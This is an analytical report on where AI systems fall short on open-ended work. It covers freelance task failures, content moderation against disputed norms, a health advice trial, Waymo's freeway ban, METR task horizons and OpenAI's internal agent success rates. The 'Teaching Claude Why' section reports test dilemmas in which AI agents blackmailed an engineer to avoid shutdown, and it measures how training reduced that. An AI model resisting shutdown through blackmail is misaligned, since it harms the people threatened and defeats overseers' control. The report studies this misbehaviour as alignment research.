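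The simple formula doesn't easily explain why agents succeed about equally often on short and long projects. A 40-hour project should contain more requirements than a four-hour one, so agents should complete it less often. Since they don't, the number of requirements probably doesn't decide the outcome of most freelance projects. One or two hard requirements, such as sound 3D geometry or a convincing voice, may decide it whatever the length.

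Mazeika and colleagues' trouble with rubrics points to a further limit of the arithmetic. If work can satisfy every item on a rubric and still look unprofessional, the client's standard is not a list of separate requirements. The arithmetic does explain how work can earn high partial scores and still rarely be accepted, and why AI can go quickly from failing a task to doing it routinely, as it did with Epoch's basic chart. But it cannot be used to predict when this will happen with the next task unless somebody knows which requirement AI still fails to meet.

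### Broken files and poor judgement

Agents can fail in different ways, such as by delivering a corrupt file or an ugly logo. Mazeika and colleagues sorted the reasons graders wrote in about 400 evaluations of the October 2025 agents into four groups.

| Fault | Share of AI deliverables | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt, empty or unusable files | 17.6% | A file in the wrong format |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% | A video of eight seconds where the client wanted eight minutes |
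| Poor quality | 45.6% | Child-like drawings made of basic shapes |
| Inconsistent parts | 14.8% | A house that looks different in each view |

The shares add up to 113.7%, because some deliverables had more than one kind of fault. If every deliverable had at least one, the overlaps can amount to no more than 13.7%, and it follows that:

- between 40% and 53% had only file faults or missing parts
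- between 47% and 60% had only faults of quality or consistency
- at most 14% had both.

Roughly half of the failures in late 2025 involved no recorded complaint about quality. Some of these would still have failed with perfect file handling, because a video that will not play can hide poor animation.

Some of the other half also had causes other than poor judgement. A robotic voice-over or a drawing made of circles and boxes may come from a model that can recognise good work but cannot produce it with the software it has. A house that changes between views is typical of image generators, which make each picture separately. Mazeika and colleagues trace many failures to agents that could not check their own work, particularly in architecture, games and websites, where checking means looking at the result and using it. So poor judgement, in the narrow sense of misjudging what the client would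 want, explains less than half of the 2025 gap and possibly much less. The four categories don't allow a closer estimate.

Tools have improved since then. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, compared with 65.7% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The average task took about 40 minutes instead of 75. The faults the Center described in July, such as the rounded prongs on the ring, also differed from the empty files of the year before. The July update does not repeat the count of faults. The claim that errors of judgement now make up a larger share of them therefore rests on examples like these and on Epoch's tasks, where coding and data analysis went fairly well and interpretation did not.

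The successes of 2025 are a reason not to treat every failure on open-ended work as a failure of judgement. Agents matched or beat the professionals on some logos, advertisements and sound effects for games, where taste matters and nobody can write down what will please. But they also delivered floor plans that did not match the client's sketches, an error anyone could confirm by comparing the two. An image generator can produce a logo in one step, whereas a floor plan requires exact work in unfamiliar software. In those first results, the available tools seem to have mattered at least as much as how completely someone could specify success.

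## Changing norms, disagreement and public settings, 2020 to 2026

A client can decide whether a logo is acceptable, but nobody has the same authority over what counts as an insult or when a driver should wait for someone else. Those questions depend on social norms, which are hard to judge a machine by. Norms differ between groups, so players in a gaming chat may trade remarks that would get them banned from a support forum. Norms also change over time, which makes them a source of concept drift. The decisions being judged also shape the norms. When a moderator lets a cruel joke stand, other members conclude that such jokes are allowed and post more of them. If the platform later trains a model on its past decisions, the model learns to allow whatever earlier moderators happened to allow.

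### The ceiling that disagreement sets

Suppose 100 people read a post and 70 call it insulting. A system that answers "insulting" will match a randomly chosen reader 70% of the time. No system can do better with a single answer, however capable it is, because "not insulting" would match only 30% of the time. The highest possible score on a whole test is the average of the majority shares across its posts. If half the posts split readers 70/30 and readers are unanimous about the rest, the highest possible score is 85%.

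Two randomly chosen readers of the first post would agree only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A system that always gives the majority answer would agree with a randomly chosen reader 70% of the time, even if it is no better than readers at interpreting the post.

Researchers often take a majority vote, which hides the disagreement. Suppose readers split 70/30 on every post. If three of them vote on each post, the 70% answer wins 78% of the time, so a system that always gives that answer would score 78%. With a hundred voters it would score close to 100%, but 30% of readers would still think its answers were wrong.

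Sometimes the system could know what divides the readers. If the 70 readers belong to one forum and the 30 to another, a system that knows where the post appeared can give each forum the answer its readers want. In Majumdar's terms, the missing context is recoverable. If readers within a single forum disagree, or the rule's open texture leaves the case undecided, more context may not help.

### Moderators who overrule one another

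Volunteers moderate Reddit's thousands of forums, called subreddits, and some subreddits publish their moderation decisions. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) examined 4.3 million moderation actions from 24 subreddits over five years. About one case in seven was disputed, meaning that different moderators took opposite actions on the same comment, such as when one removed it and another restored it.

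Almost half of these disputes involved a bot, and many of the bots were crude keyword filters, so not all of the disputes were disagreements about norms. One bot removed a comment as racist because its writer joked about being a "europoor". Another enforced a ban on transgender topics by searching for "tren", and removed a comment containing "entrenched". People usually reversed such removals. Disputes between people are better evidence of a ceiling. Trolling, harassment and organised raids from other forums were more common among disputed cases than undisputed ones, and all three require a moderator to guess the writer's intent.

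The researchers then gave six language models a forum's description, its rules and a comment, and asked whether to approve or remove the comment. They scored the answers with macro-F1, which averages a score for each of the two options. Random guessing would score about 0.5, because half the sampled comments had ended in approval and half in removal. The best model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama, scored 0.61 on comments where human moderators had not disagreed and 0.51 on comments where they had.

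Disagreement can't be the whole explanation, since 0.61 is also poor. The models saw each comment without the conversation around it, and a joke between regulars may look like harassment on its own. The researchers also treated the last action as correct, although in a dispute the last moderator to act may just have been the most persistent. Moderators who overruled another had, on average, only 51 days' more experience. Most of the forums were political, and the study did not test the largest models of the time, so the scores are a poor guide to how a leading system would do with the whole thread.

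### Applying somebody else's rules

A moderation system can read the platform's current policy with each post, as the expense system did with the meal policy. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, 2026) tested how well this works on Bluesky, a social network that makes its posts and moderation labels public. They labelled 4,000 posts themselves under Bluesky's rules. Of the 1,000 chosen at random, 27 broke the rules.

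Moderation has two kinds of error. Precision is the share of flagged posts that really break the rules, and recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the system flags. The usual summary is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

On the random posts, Google's Gemini 3.5 caught about 18 of the 27 rule-breaking posts and wrongly flagged about 15 others (precision 0.55, recall 0.67, F1 0.60). Bluesky's own system, which combines software and human moderators, wrongly flagged none but caught only about three (F1 0.22). Gemini's F1 was clearly better, but a platform that removed everything Gemini flagged would delete nearly as many acceptable posts as unacceptable ones. These figures are rough because the sample had only 27 rule-breaking posts.

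Much of the models' apparent bad judgement came from missing instructions. When they received only the names and short definitions of the banned categories, they flagged far too many posts. Adding the detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the number of flags and raised F1 by up to 25%. But Llama Guard 4, a safety model that Meta trained on a fixed list of harms, made poor use of the extra rules. It scored 0.14 with its own list and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy, while the general model it came from scored 0.44 with Bluesky's policy.

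The researchers also found that when two models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, reached different decisions on a post, they tended to cite different parts of the policy. For example, one would quote the definition of rudeness while the other quoted an exception to it. Two of the researchers independently judged which decision was better, and their agreement was 0.27 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. When the team first labelled the posts as safe or unsafe, agreement had been 0.81. The models therefore seem to disagree mainly where people do, and a more capable model would not settle those cases.

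That experiment used one policy throughout, while Dong, She and colleagues (2026), in *GMP*, applied different rules to the same 2,000 texts. They wrote a set of rules for each of four settings, and each set allowed anything it did not forbid. The rules for shopping reviews banned all insults. The rules for live chat at a video game tournament banned insults about gender and some kinds of hate and discrimination, but allowed ordinary trash talk. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a precision of 0.72 under the shopping rules and 0.51 under the gaming rules. Dong and colleagues suggest that models react to offensive words even when the rules allow them.

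Some of this drop may have occurred because violations became rarer. General insults were the most common violation in the collection, so permitting them left far fewer violations to find. Precision falls when violations are rarer, even if a model is just as good at telling them from acceptable texts. For example, a model that catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 20% of acceptable texts has a precision of 80% when half the texts break the rules, but 50% when only a fifth do. The result is consistent with a model that ignores permissions, but precision alone can't prove it. Showing models two worked examples raised the average F1 on this task by only 0.03.

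*Case as Judge* (2026) warns that small changes in a policy's wording can alter decisions about content that hasn't changed. It proposes that a system compare each new post with past cases and decide by a vote among the labels of those that are similar enough. Moderators would then change a policy by relabelling old cases instead of rewriting instructions. In the Bluesky experiment, Gemini 3.5 did about as well with past decisions (an F1 of 0.59) as with written rules, but using past decisions cost nearly three times as much. Relabelling also requires someone to decide which old cases the new norm affects. None of these experiments followed a platform through a real change of policy.

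### The Oxford health trial

When people ask for health advice, they hold much of the context themselves but don't know which details matter. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, studied this with 1,298 people in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each. Four other doctors listed the conditions that a patient should consider.

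Each participant read a scenario as if it were their own situation, then named the relevant conditions and chose what to do, from caring for themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models or, as a control, whatever they would normally use, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. They also gave the scenarios directly to the models. The table shows how often at least one relevant condition appeared at each stage.

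| Stage | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model reads the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model talks with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant gives a final answer | Below 34.5% | Below 34.5% | Below 34.5% |

The first failures were in how participants described the problem. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's opening message left out important information, and the participant mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16. The models also made mistakes. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

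The second loss was larger. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Participants put an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 39% were relevant, so they chose among the suggestions hardly better than chance. Compared with participants who used the models, the control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

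The contrast between 95% for the models alone and 34% for people using them may exaggerate the problem somewhat. An answer counted as correct if any one of the listed conditions matched, which favours long lists, and participants wrote short ones. The question about what to do had five fixed options, so list length didn't affect the score. On that question, the models alone were right 56.3% of the time, while people using them were right less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group. The participants were also imagining an illness, and someone in real pain might describe their symptoms more fully or ask more questions.

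Ordinary tests did not reveal these losses. The models did well on medical exam questions about the same conditions, and when the researchers replaced the participants with patients simulated by an AI model, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. Whoever writes an exam question has already selected the facts that matter, much as whoever sets a self-contained office task has already collected the files.

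### What newer models have shown

The models in the trial dated from 2024. Later work suggests that having the system ask questions can reduce the first loss. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to five versions of a health assistant built on Google's Gemini. One version let the user lead the conversation, and the others interviewed the user before offering possible diagnoses. The interviewing versions were about 28% more accurate on average. A list of five diagnoses counted as accurate if it included the clinician's diagnosis. Whether the assistant followed the standard questions that doctors learn or chose its own made no clear difference.

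The assistant also did better than doctors who read the same conversations, although those doctors could not ask their own questions or examine anyone. The study relied on users to report their diagnoses, and only 1,228 did. More importantly, it scored the assistant's list, not what users concluded from it. So it gives good evidence about the first loss in the Oxford trial, but no evidence about the second, larger loss.

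Evidence on whether newer models judge urgency better is mixed. In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) tested 22 ChatGPT models on 45 written cases and found no overall improvement with newer versions. The most accurate model was o1-mini, at 74%. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues reported that OpenAI's health service recommended less urgent care than was needed in 51.6% of emergencies. That figure came from only four cases, each in 16 variants.

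*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the same 60 cases. The models chose an acceptable level of urgency 82% of the time. On the four emergency cases, their answers were scored as not urgent enough 17% of the time in the original multiple-choice format and 50% of the time when they answered in their own words. All of the free-text answers scored this way recommended same-day care, which the researchers had to record as "within 24 to 48 hours" because the only more urgent option was going to the emergency department now. In a separate asthma case, three models chose the emergency option at most a quarter of the time when they had to pick a letter, but recommended emergency care every time in free text.

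So the alarming figure for emergencies was not a stable property of the models. It came partly from the specification, which forced graded and conditional advice onto a four-point scale. But the 82% came from single messages that already contained the facts, so it can't show how a worried person would fare in conversation. Repeating the Oxford trial with current models that ask questions would test that more directly.

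### A safe average and a closed freeway

Success is easier to measure in driving than in moderation. Waymo, the robotaxi company, has published comparisons in which its cars have roughly 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. These are the company's own figures, but they cover many millions of miles and measure an outcome people care about.

In November 2026, California barred Waymo's autonomous cars from its freeways. On November 5, three of them drove into a section of Highway 101 that was closed for construction, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). A widely shared video also showed a Waymo car trying to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic, a maneuver called a traffic break. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles said the cars had kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective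 measures (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Waymo replied that the incidents near the construction site had caused no collisions or injuries. It also stopped its freeway rides in other states, its second pause over safety problems in 2026, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

The good average and the ban are compatible, partly because unusual situations make up so little of the distance. Suppose one mile in 10,000 involves a closure or an officer directing traffic, and that on those miles the cars have ten times as many injury crashes as people. If they have 80% fewer everywhere else, their overall rate relative to people is

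0.9999 × 0.20 + 0.0001 × 10 ≈ 0.201,

which is still about 80% fewer. Even if the cars were a hundred times as dangerous as people on the unusual miles, the overall reduction would be 79%.

The crash rate also leaves out the behaviour that worried the regulator, because a car that enters a closed lane without hurting anyone does not add to the injury count, even if workers were standing there. Freeway rides were available in only some of Waymo's 15 metropolitan areas, so the average may mostly reflect driving on city streets.

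Most driving consists of keeping to a lane, watching distances and reacting quickly, and a computer that never gets tired or drunk has large advantages at these tasks. A traffic break also requires the driver to work out what other people are doing. Drivers usually pass a slow car, but everyone should stay behind a patrol car that is driving slowly on purpose. The Waymo car may have recognised the vehicles but not the purpose of the manoeuvre, although the video alone does not show why it tried to pass.

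People also drive into closed lanes, and without knowing how often, these incidents don't show that Waymo's cars do it more. But cars running the same software can all repeat a mistake, which separate human drivers usually don't, and three cars entering one closure is consistent with that concern. A regulator could reasonably accept the crash figures and still bar Waymo's cars from freeways until the company had fixed the fault.

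### Teaching norms by cases and by reasons

Developers can respond to each failure by training the model on more examples of it. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with teaching a model the reasons behind good conduct. The researchers trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different material and measured how often they misbehaved, averaged over three fictional dilemmas in which Claude models had behaved badly before. In each dilemma, an AI agent can reach its goal by doing something plainly wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

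| Training material | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with ethical reasoning added | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same with more examples | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

Thousands of examples of correct behaviour made only a modest difference until the answers also explained why the behaviour was right. In the advice conversations, a user has the dilemma and the AI only discusses it. These conversations were much less like the test, yet they worked as well as 28 times as much material that resembled it. The quality of the reasoning seems to have been essential. Misbehaviour was 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its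 constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why.

In the more important comparison, separate automated audits looked for many kinds of bad behaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in these audits, and the model trained on advice had the best overall result. Training on such dilemmas may even do harm, because a developer who sees the test score improve could wrongly conclude that the underlying problem is gone.

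One reason is that a set of cases can fit many norms, just as the pictures of stars and moons fit a rule about position. A model that declines to blackmail in every example may have learned to respect people's privacy, or only to be wary of emails about affairs. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this ambiguity in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They first trained two models on documents about different statements of values, then gave both the same examples of good behaviour. The models drew different values from those examples.

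These experiments come from one company's models and tests, and others have had less success. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports early results in which the effects of training on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI tended to disappear after the model learned to reason at length. The effects also failed to carry over to more realistic tests. Kutasov and colleagues had found that the benefits of their documents survived further reinforcement learning, but the two teams used different documents and models, so it isn't clear which difference mattered. Kutasov and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no systematic evidence on how their methods scale, and that the methods could become less effective as models become more capable. Training on reasons is therefore promising, with one well-documented success, but it is not yet a dependable way to give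 a model a norm.

A norm against blackmail is also easy to choose, because almost everyone rejects blackmail. A company can use a constitution to teach a model which reasons the company endorses, but that can't make the moderators of a political forum agree about a cruel joke. A model that reasoned well about the joke might explain the disagreement better to both sides, but the 70% ceiling would still apply to its decision.

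## Judgement where feedback is slow or absent, late 2026

A moderator who removes a harmless joke may hear about it through an appeal within days. A scientist who picks a poor research question may need years to find out, and nobody learns how the rejected questions would have turned out. Psychologists described how such delays affect human judgement well before anyone trained a language model, and much of their account also applies to machines.

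### Kind and wicked environments

In *Educating Intuition* (2001), the psychologist Robin Hogarth called a learning environment *kind* if it gives people prompt and accurate feedback on their judgements, and *wicked* if the feedback is late, missing or misleading. One of his examples is a doctor in early twentieth-century New York who had a reputation for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. The doctor examined patients by feeling their tongues and didn't wash his hands between them, so he infected the people he had diagnosed. Because his predictions kept coming true, he became more confident in a skill he did not have.

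Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds, while Daniel Kahneman had documented confident experts whose predictions were poor. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed that reliable intuition has two requirements. The situation must contain regular patterns, so that what a person can observe predicts what will happen. The person must also have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Firefighting and chess meet both requirements. Share prices follow too few patterns that an investor can see, so decades of stock picking teach little. They also warned that a person's confidence is a poor sign of whether the requirements were met.

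Both requirements have counterparts in machine learning. If the input does not predict the answer, Majumdar's reliability ceiling is low and training cannot raise it. A network's adjustable numbers change only in response to a score, so the network learns slowly when scores come late and learns the wrong things when they are misleading. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) write that models tend to be worse at tasks nobody can verify because they depend on plentiful data and reliable feedback. They quote a risk report in which METR found agents exceptionally strong where they could easily check progress and try many approaches, but significantly worse than human experts in judgement.

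Delay does the most damage when the outcome also depends on luck. Suppose one way of choosing projects leads to a useful result 60% of the time and another 50%. Telling the two apart by the usual statistical standards takes about 385 projects chosen each way. One computer can finish all 770 in just over two hours if each is a short program that a verifier tests in ten seconds, but a laboratory that runs ten projects at once would need 77 years if each takes a year.

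A model can partly make up for slow or missing feedback by reading about other people's projects. But scientists publish few of their failures, and the record never includes the projects they turned down. Developers can also train a model to imitate experts' choices, which gives it immediate feedback, but only about what the experts think. If the experts learned in a wicked environment, where feedback is missing or misleading, the model will copy their mistakes.

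Slow feedback makes this kind of work harder for people too, so both people and machines are likely to score lower on it. That alone is not a reason to expect machines to fall further behind people.

### A working week, with estimated times

On 20 November 2026, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the leading models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

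These figures fit METR's earlier ones. In January METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 5 hours 20 minutes. Going from there to 40 hours takes 2.9 doublings, or ten and a half months at the reported doubling time of 3.6 months. That doubling time falls between METR's January estimates of 4.3 months for the period since 2023 and 2.9 months for the period since 2024.

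The human times are less reliable. As of January, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. Faisal reports that the times in the new set are also mostly estimates. If every estimate is twice as long as it should be, the true horizon is half the reported one, but the doubling time stays the same. If the estimates overshoot more for longer tasks, which are harder to estimate, the trend is also less steep than it looks.

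### Designing a test that METR would use

METR also included tasks that no program can grade. In one, a model designs a new evaluation of AI systems, and METR's researchers score the design. The model has to choose an ability worth measuring, invent tasks that reflect it, and foresee how an AI could score well without having the ability. Feedback on these choices is slow because a flawed test can look sound until later models do suspiciously well on it.

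*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), citing an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR's employees did not consider any of the AI designs useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The first finding is probably about whether METR would use a particular design, and the second about where a model's work falls on a graded scale, so the two need not conflict. A proposal can roughly meet METR's standard for competent work and still not be one that its researchers want to run. This reading is an inference, because Newsroom America does not define the bar.

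The grades are more informative than the count of useful designs, which would presumably have been zero a year ago too. They suggest a large improvement in twelve months on a task with no verifier, but they don't show how far the models trail people. METR's researchers must sometimes reject their colleagues' ideas too, just as the maintainers in METR's software study turned down about a third of the human fixes. A fair comparison would need human proposals scored the same way, by people who did not know whether a person or a model had written each one.

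Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and incoming professor at the University of California, Berkeley, welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. He thinks a fuller understanding will take much more work. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish, and METR has only a few of these tasks so far.

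METR (2026) had already noticed a similar weakness in Claude Mythos 5 in June. It ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations. But on a more open-ended research task, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise.

Some research judgement can be tested with faster feedback. Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, describes a benchmark in which a model designs experiments to find, for example, the best way to adapt another model to a specific task. A model that picks more informative experiments reaches the same result with less compute, so the amount it uses is a measure of its "research taste". Scores began to rise faster around the start of 2026. However, the benchmark's designers choose the goal in advance, so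 it doesn't test how well a model decides what is worth studying.

### Scoring philosophical arguments

In METR's other judgement test, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR probably used Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), a dataset from the nonprofit Redwood Research, since METR (2026) had used it in September to evaluate Claude Mythos 5.1.

Nobody can grade an answer to whether people have free will. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, avoid this difficulty by asking only how good a specific objection to a position is. Experts rate each objection from 0 to 1 on seven scales, such as whether it is correct, how central its target is to the position, and how good it is overall.

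One argument is meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of her beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One objection is that the premise about her belief already contains an "ought". This objection fails because the premise only reports what she thinks, and three experts rated the objection between 0 and 0.05 overall. Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, gave it 0.9 for strength and full marks for correctness. The experts gave between 0.95 and 1 to another objection, that the moral claim enters through the other premise, since anyone who calls all her beliefs true is endorsing her moral beliefs too.

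Cooper and colleagues thought this mistake was fairly typical, with the model reaching a verdict without much thought. Yet when they let the models of 2025 reason at length before answering, the scores did not usually improve. Reasoning at length was behind the rapid progress in mathematics and code, so the result fits Yin and colleagues' finding that skill at checkable tasks carried over only partly to open-ended ones.

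The current dataset has 560 positions, 1,461 objections and 2,140 expert ratings. Epoch AI explains that a model's score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. The human baseline comes from about 50 objections that four to six people rated independently. Because the raters did not fully agree, a perfect judge would be expected to score only about 85.

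LMCA makes up 60% of Redwood's Conceptual Reasoning Index. Claude Opus 5 led the index in August 2026 with 73.6, when the best achievable score was about 91. The other two tests can contribute at most 40 points, so its LMCA score must have been at least 56. Cooper and colleagues describe the best LMCA scores as still well below 85. Index scores had risen steadily since late 2024 with no sign of levelling off.

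One of those other tests has 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory, the study of rational choice, each with a correct answer. Claude Fable 5 got 98% right. LMCA also covers decision theory, so ignorance of the field is unlikely to explain the lower scores on LMCA. However, multiple-choice questions may be easier, and LMCA covers other subjects as well.

The gap between models and people on LMCA is also hard to interpret. Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the objections, so a high score mostly means agreement with one researcher and a few colleagues. The researchers deliberately added AI-written objections on which the best AI judges disagreed, and some that those judges had wrongly rated highly. This makes the test harder for models in particular and could exaggerate their disadvantage. But the scores could also hide that disadvantage, because a model could do fairly well by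 recognising the writing style. The long objections that the researchers wrote themselves were nearly always strong, and the AI-written ones were disproportionately weak.

Developers could also train models on expert ratings like these. The feedback would be quick, but a model would learn from it which arguments these experts find convincing. Its judgement would then be about as good as theirs, and in these subjects people seldom find out that they were wrong.

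### What OpenAI and Google measured on their own work

AI companies can see how well agents do work that their own staff need done. OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates how often the company's coding agents complete researchers' tasks without human intervention, and groups the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

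OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents, so the rise does not measure improvement in the models alone. The direction of the bias is unclear. People may give agents harder work as they come to trust them, which would hide progress, or they may learn which jobs suit agents, which would exaggerate it.

Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model for its users. This fits poorly with a simple division between checkable and uncheckable work, because a program can test whether serving code is fast and gives the right output, whereas deciding whether a training run looks healthy takes some judgement. A plausible explanation is that serving code has to fit a large existing system and meet many requirements at once, while the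 same few warning signs recur across training runs and soon prove right or wrong. Monitoring may therefore be the kinder environment, in Kahneman and Klein's terms.

In a September report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, according to the November rates, its agents were finishing about a third of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that staff gave them. These can both be true, because a system may complete some well-defined tasks of several days and still fail at most of the shorter ones people assign. According to the September report, people still set OpenAI's research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

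The agents matter to the people who use them despite their low success rates. In response to a hypothetical survey question, the median OpenAI researcher said they would give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the agents.

Google has started to publish similar information in the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes the model's abilities and risks. According to Faisal, Ramez Naam used that information to derive a horizon of about nine minutes at an 80% success rate on work inside the company.

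### Testing Naam's comparison

Naam's adjusted figure for OpenAI is 16 minutes. Naam compares each company's adjusted figure with the METR horizon expected from its model's general benchmark results, which gives ratios of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. Naam blames the way benchmarks are made. Evaluators prefer tasks that a program can mark as passed or failed, which selects tidy problems over the untidy ones of real work.

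METR's formula shows how much these ratios depend on the 80% level. The table fits the formula to OpenAI's two time bands, placed at 2.8 and 5.7 hours. The last two rows show how the results would change if the October rates were off by two percentage points.

| OpenAI's agents | Success, 2–4 hours | Success, 4–8 hours | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
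| October | 46% | 35% | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
| October, steeper | 48% | 33% | 2 hours 35 minutes | 34 minutes |
| October, flatter | 44% | 37% | 1 hour 36 minutes | 4 minutes |

The October row reproduces Naam's 16 minutes. But that is far shorter than the tasks used to calculate it, and tiny changes in the success rates can move it anywhere from 4 to 34 minutes. The 50% horizon is much steadier. Comparing it with METR's 40-hour working week gives a ratio of about 18, roughly half of Naam's figure for OpenAI.

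How fast progress appears also depends on the reliability level. Naam argues that OpenAI's internal horizon has grown far more slowly than the forecasts, and at 80% it hardly grew at all between March and October. At 50% it grew by a factor of 2.6, doubling about every five months. That is not much slower than METR's 3.6 months, given how rough the numbers are. Naam's choice of 80% is still defensible, since someone who wants to hand over a job without checking it cares more about reliability than about an even chance of success.

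The benchmark side of the comparison is uncertain too. Naam estimated the METR horizons in these ratios from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's general index, rather than using measured horizons, and acknowledges the objection that ECI may not be the ideal measure. When Naam replaces the matched models with an estimate for the best model available on 1 September, the ratios rise to 133 and 177.

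A ratio of 18 would still be large if both sides measured human time in the same way, but they may not. The contractors who fixed issues in METR's code took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates describe an employee who knows the project, a task of 2 hours 13 minutes would take a skilled outsider between 11 and 40 hours. The top of that range matches METR's figure of a working week. Differences in how human time was measured could therefore account for most of the gap, but the range comes from a handful of issues in one organisation, so it can't establish that they account for all of it.

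Such an explanation would partly support Naam. It would mean that agents do about as well as capable outsiders but lack the background that employees have, and the need for that background is a large part of what makes real work messy. But someone could supply this context, and a company could try to do so with better documentation or a longer memory for its agents. The explanation would not be evidence that the models lack judgement.

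To measure success, METR mostly uses a program to grade the finished result, while OpenAI estimates whether the agent finished without intervention. OpenAI's measure may give no credit for a sound attempt that a researcher interrupts because the plan has changed, and it may count flawed work as a success if the researcher doesn't notice the fault.

Another objection Naam lists is that some of the tasks staff assign may be impossible. An employee can ask an agent to fix a fault that doesn't exist or to use data it has no permission to open. If a fifth of all tasks were like this, no agent could succeed on more than 80% of even the shortest ones, and its 80% horizon would be close to zero however capable it was. METR's benchmark should contain few such tasks, because METR checks its tasks beforehand and removes or repairs those with confusing instructions or faulty scoring. Nobody does that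 checking in ordinary work. An agent that recognised an impossible request early and reported it would show the kind of judgement these measurements are meant to capture, but its success rate would not rise.

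## The dispute over whether the limit is temporary or structural

Few people deny that AI systems still have trouble with open-ended work. The dispute is about whether later systems will too, and it arises partly because people use similar words to defend different claims.

### Three different claims

The *impossibility claim* is that no machine could ever do open-ended work as well as people. The *design claim* is that the limit is structural, so systems built like today's could not match people at this work no matter how much computing power and data they had. The *not-yet claim* is only that today's systems cannot match them.

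A failed test supports the not-yet claim but provides little evidence about the others. To defend the design claim, someone also has to identify the design feature that causes the failure and explain why further training would not overcome it.

Writers sometimes switch between calling the limit structural and calling it temporary. In 2023 Chatham House, a London policy institute, called AI "inherently limited" in its capacity to replicate human intelligence, which sounds like a structural limit. Later in the same text it said it was undeniable that AI will someday succeed where it now struggles, which fits only a temporary one. One of its examples was that nobody had deployed self-driving cars at scale, but Waymo now operates in 15 metropolitan areas.

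### Reckoning and judgement

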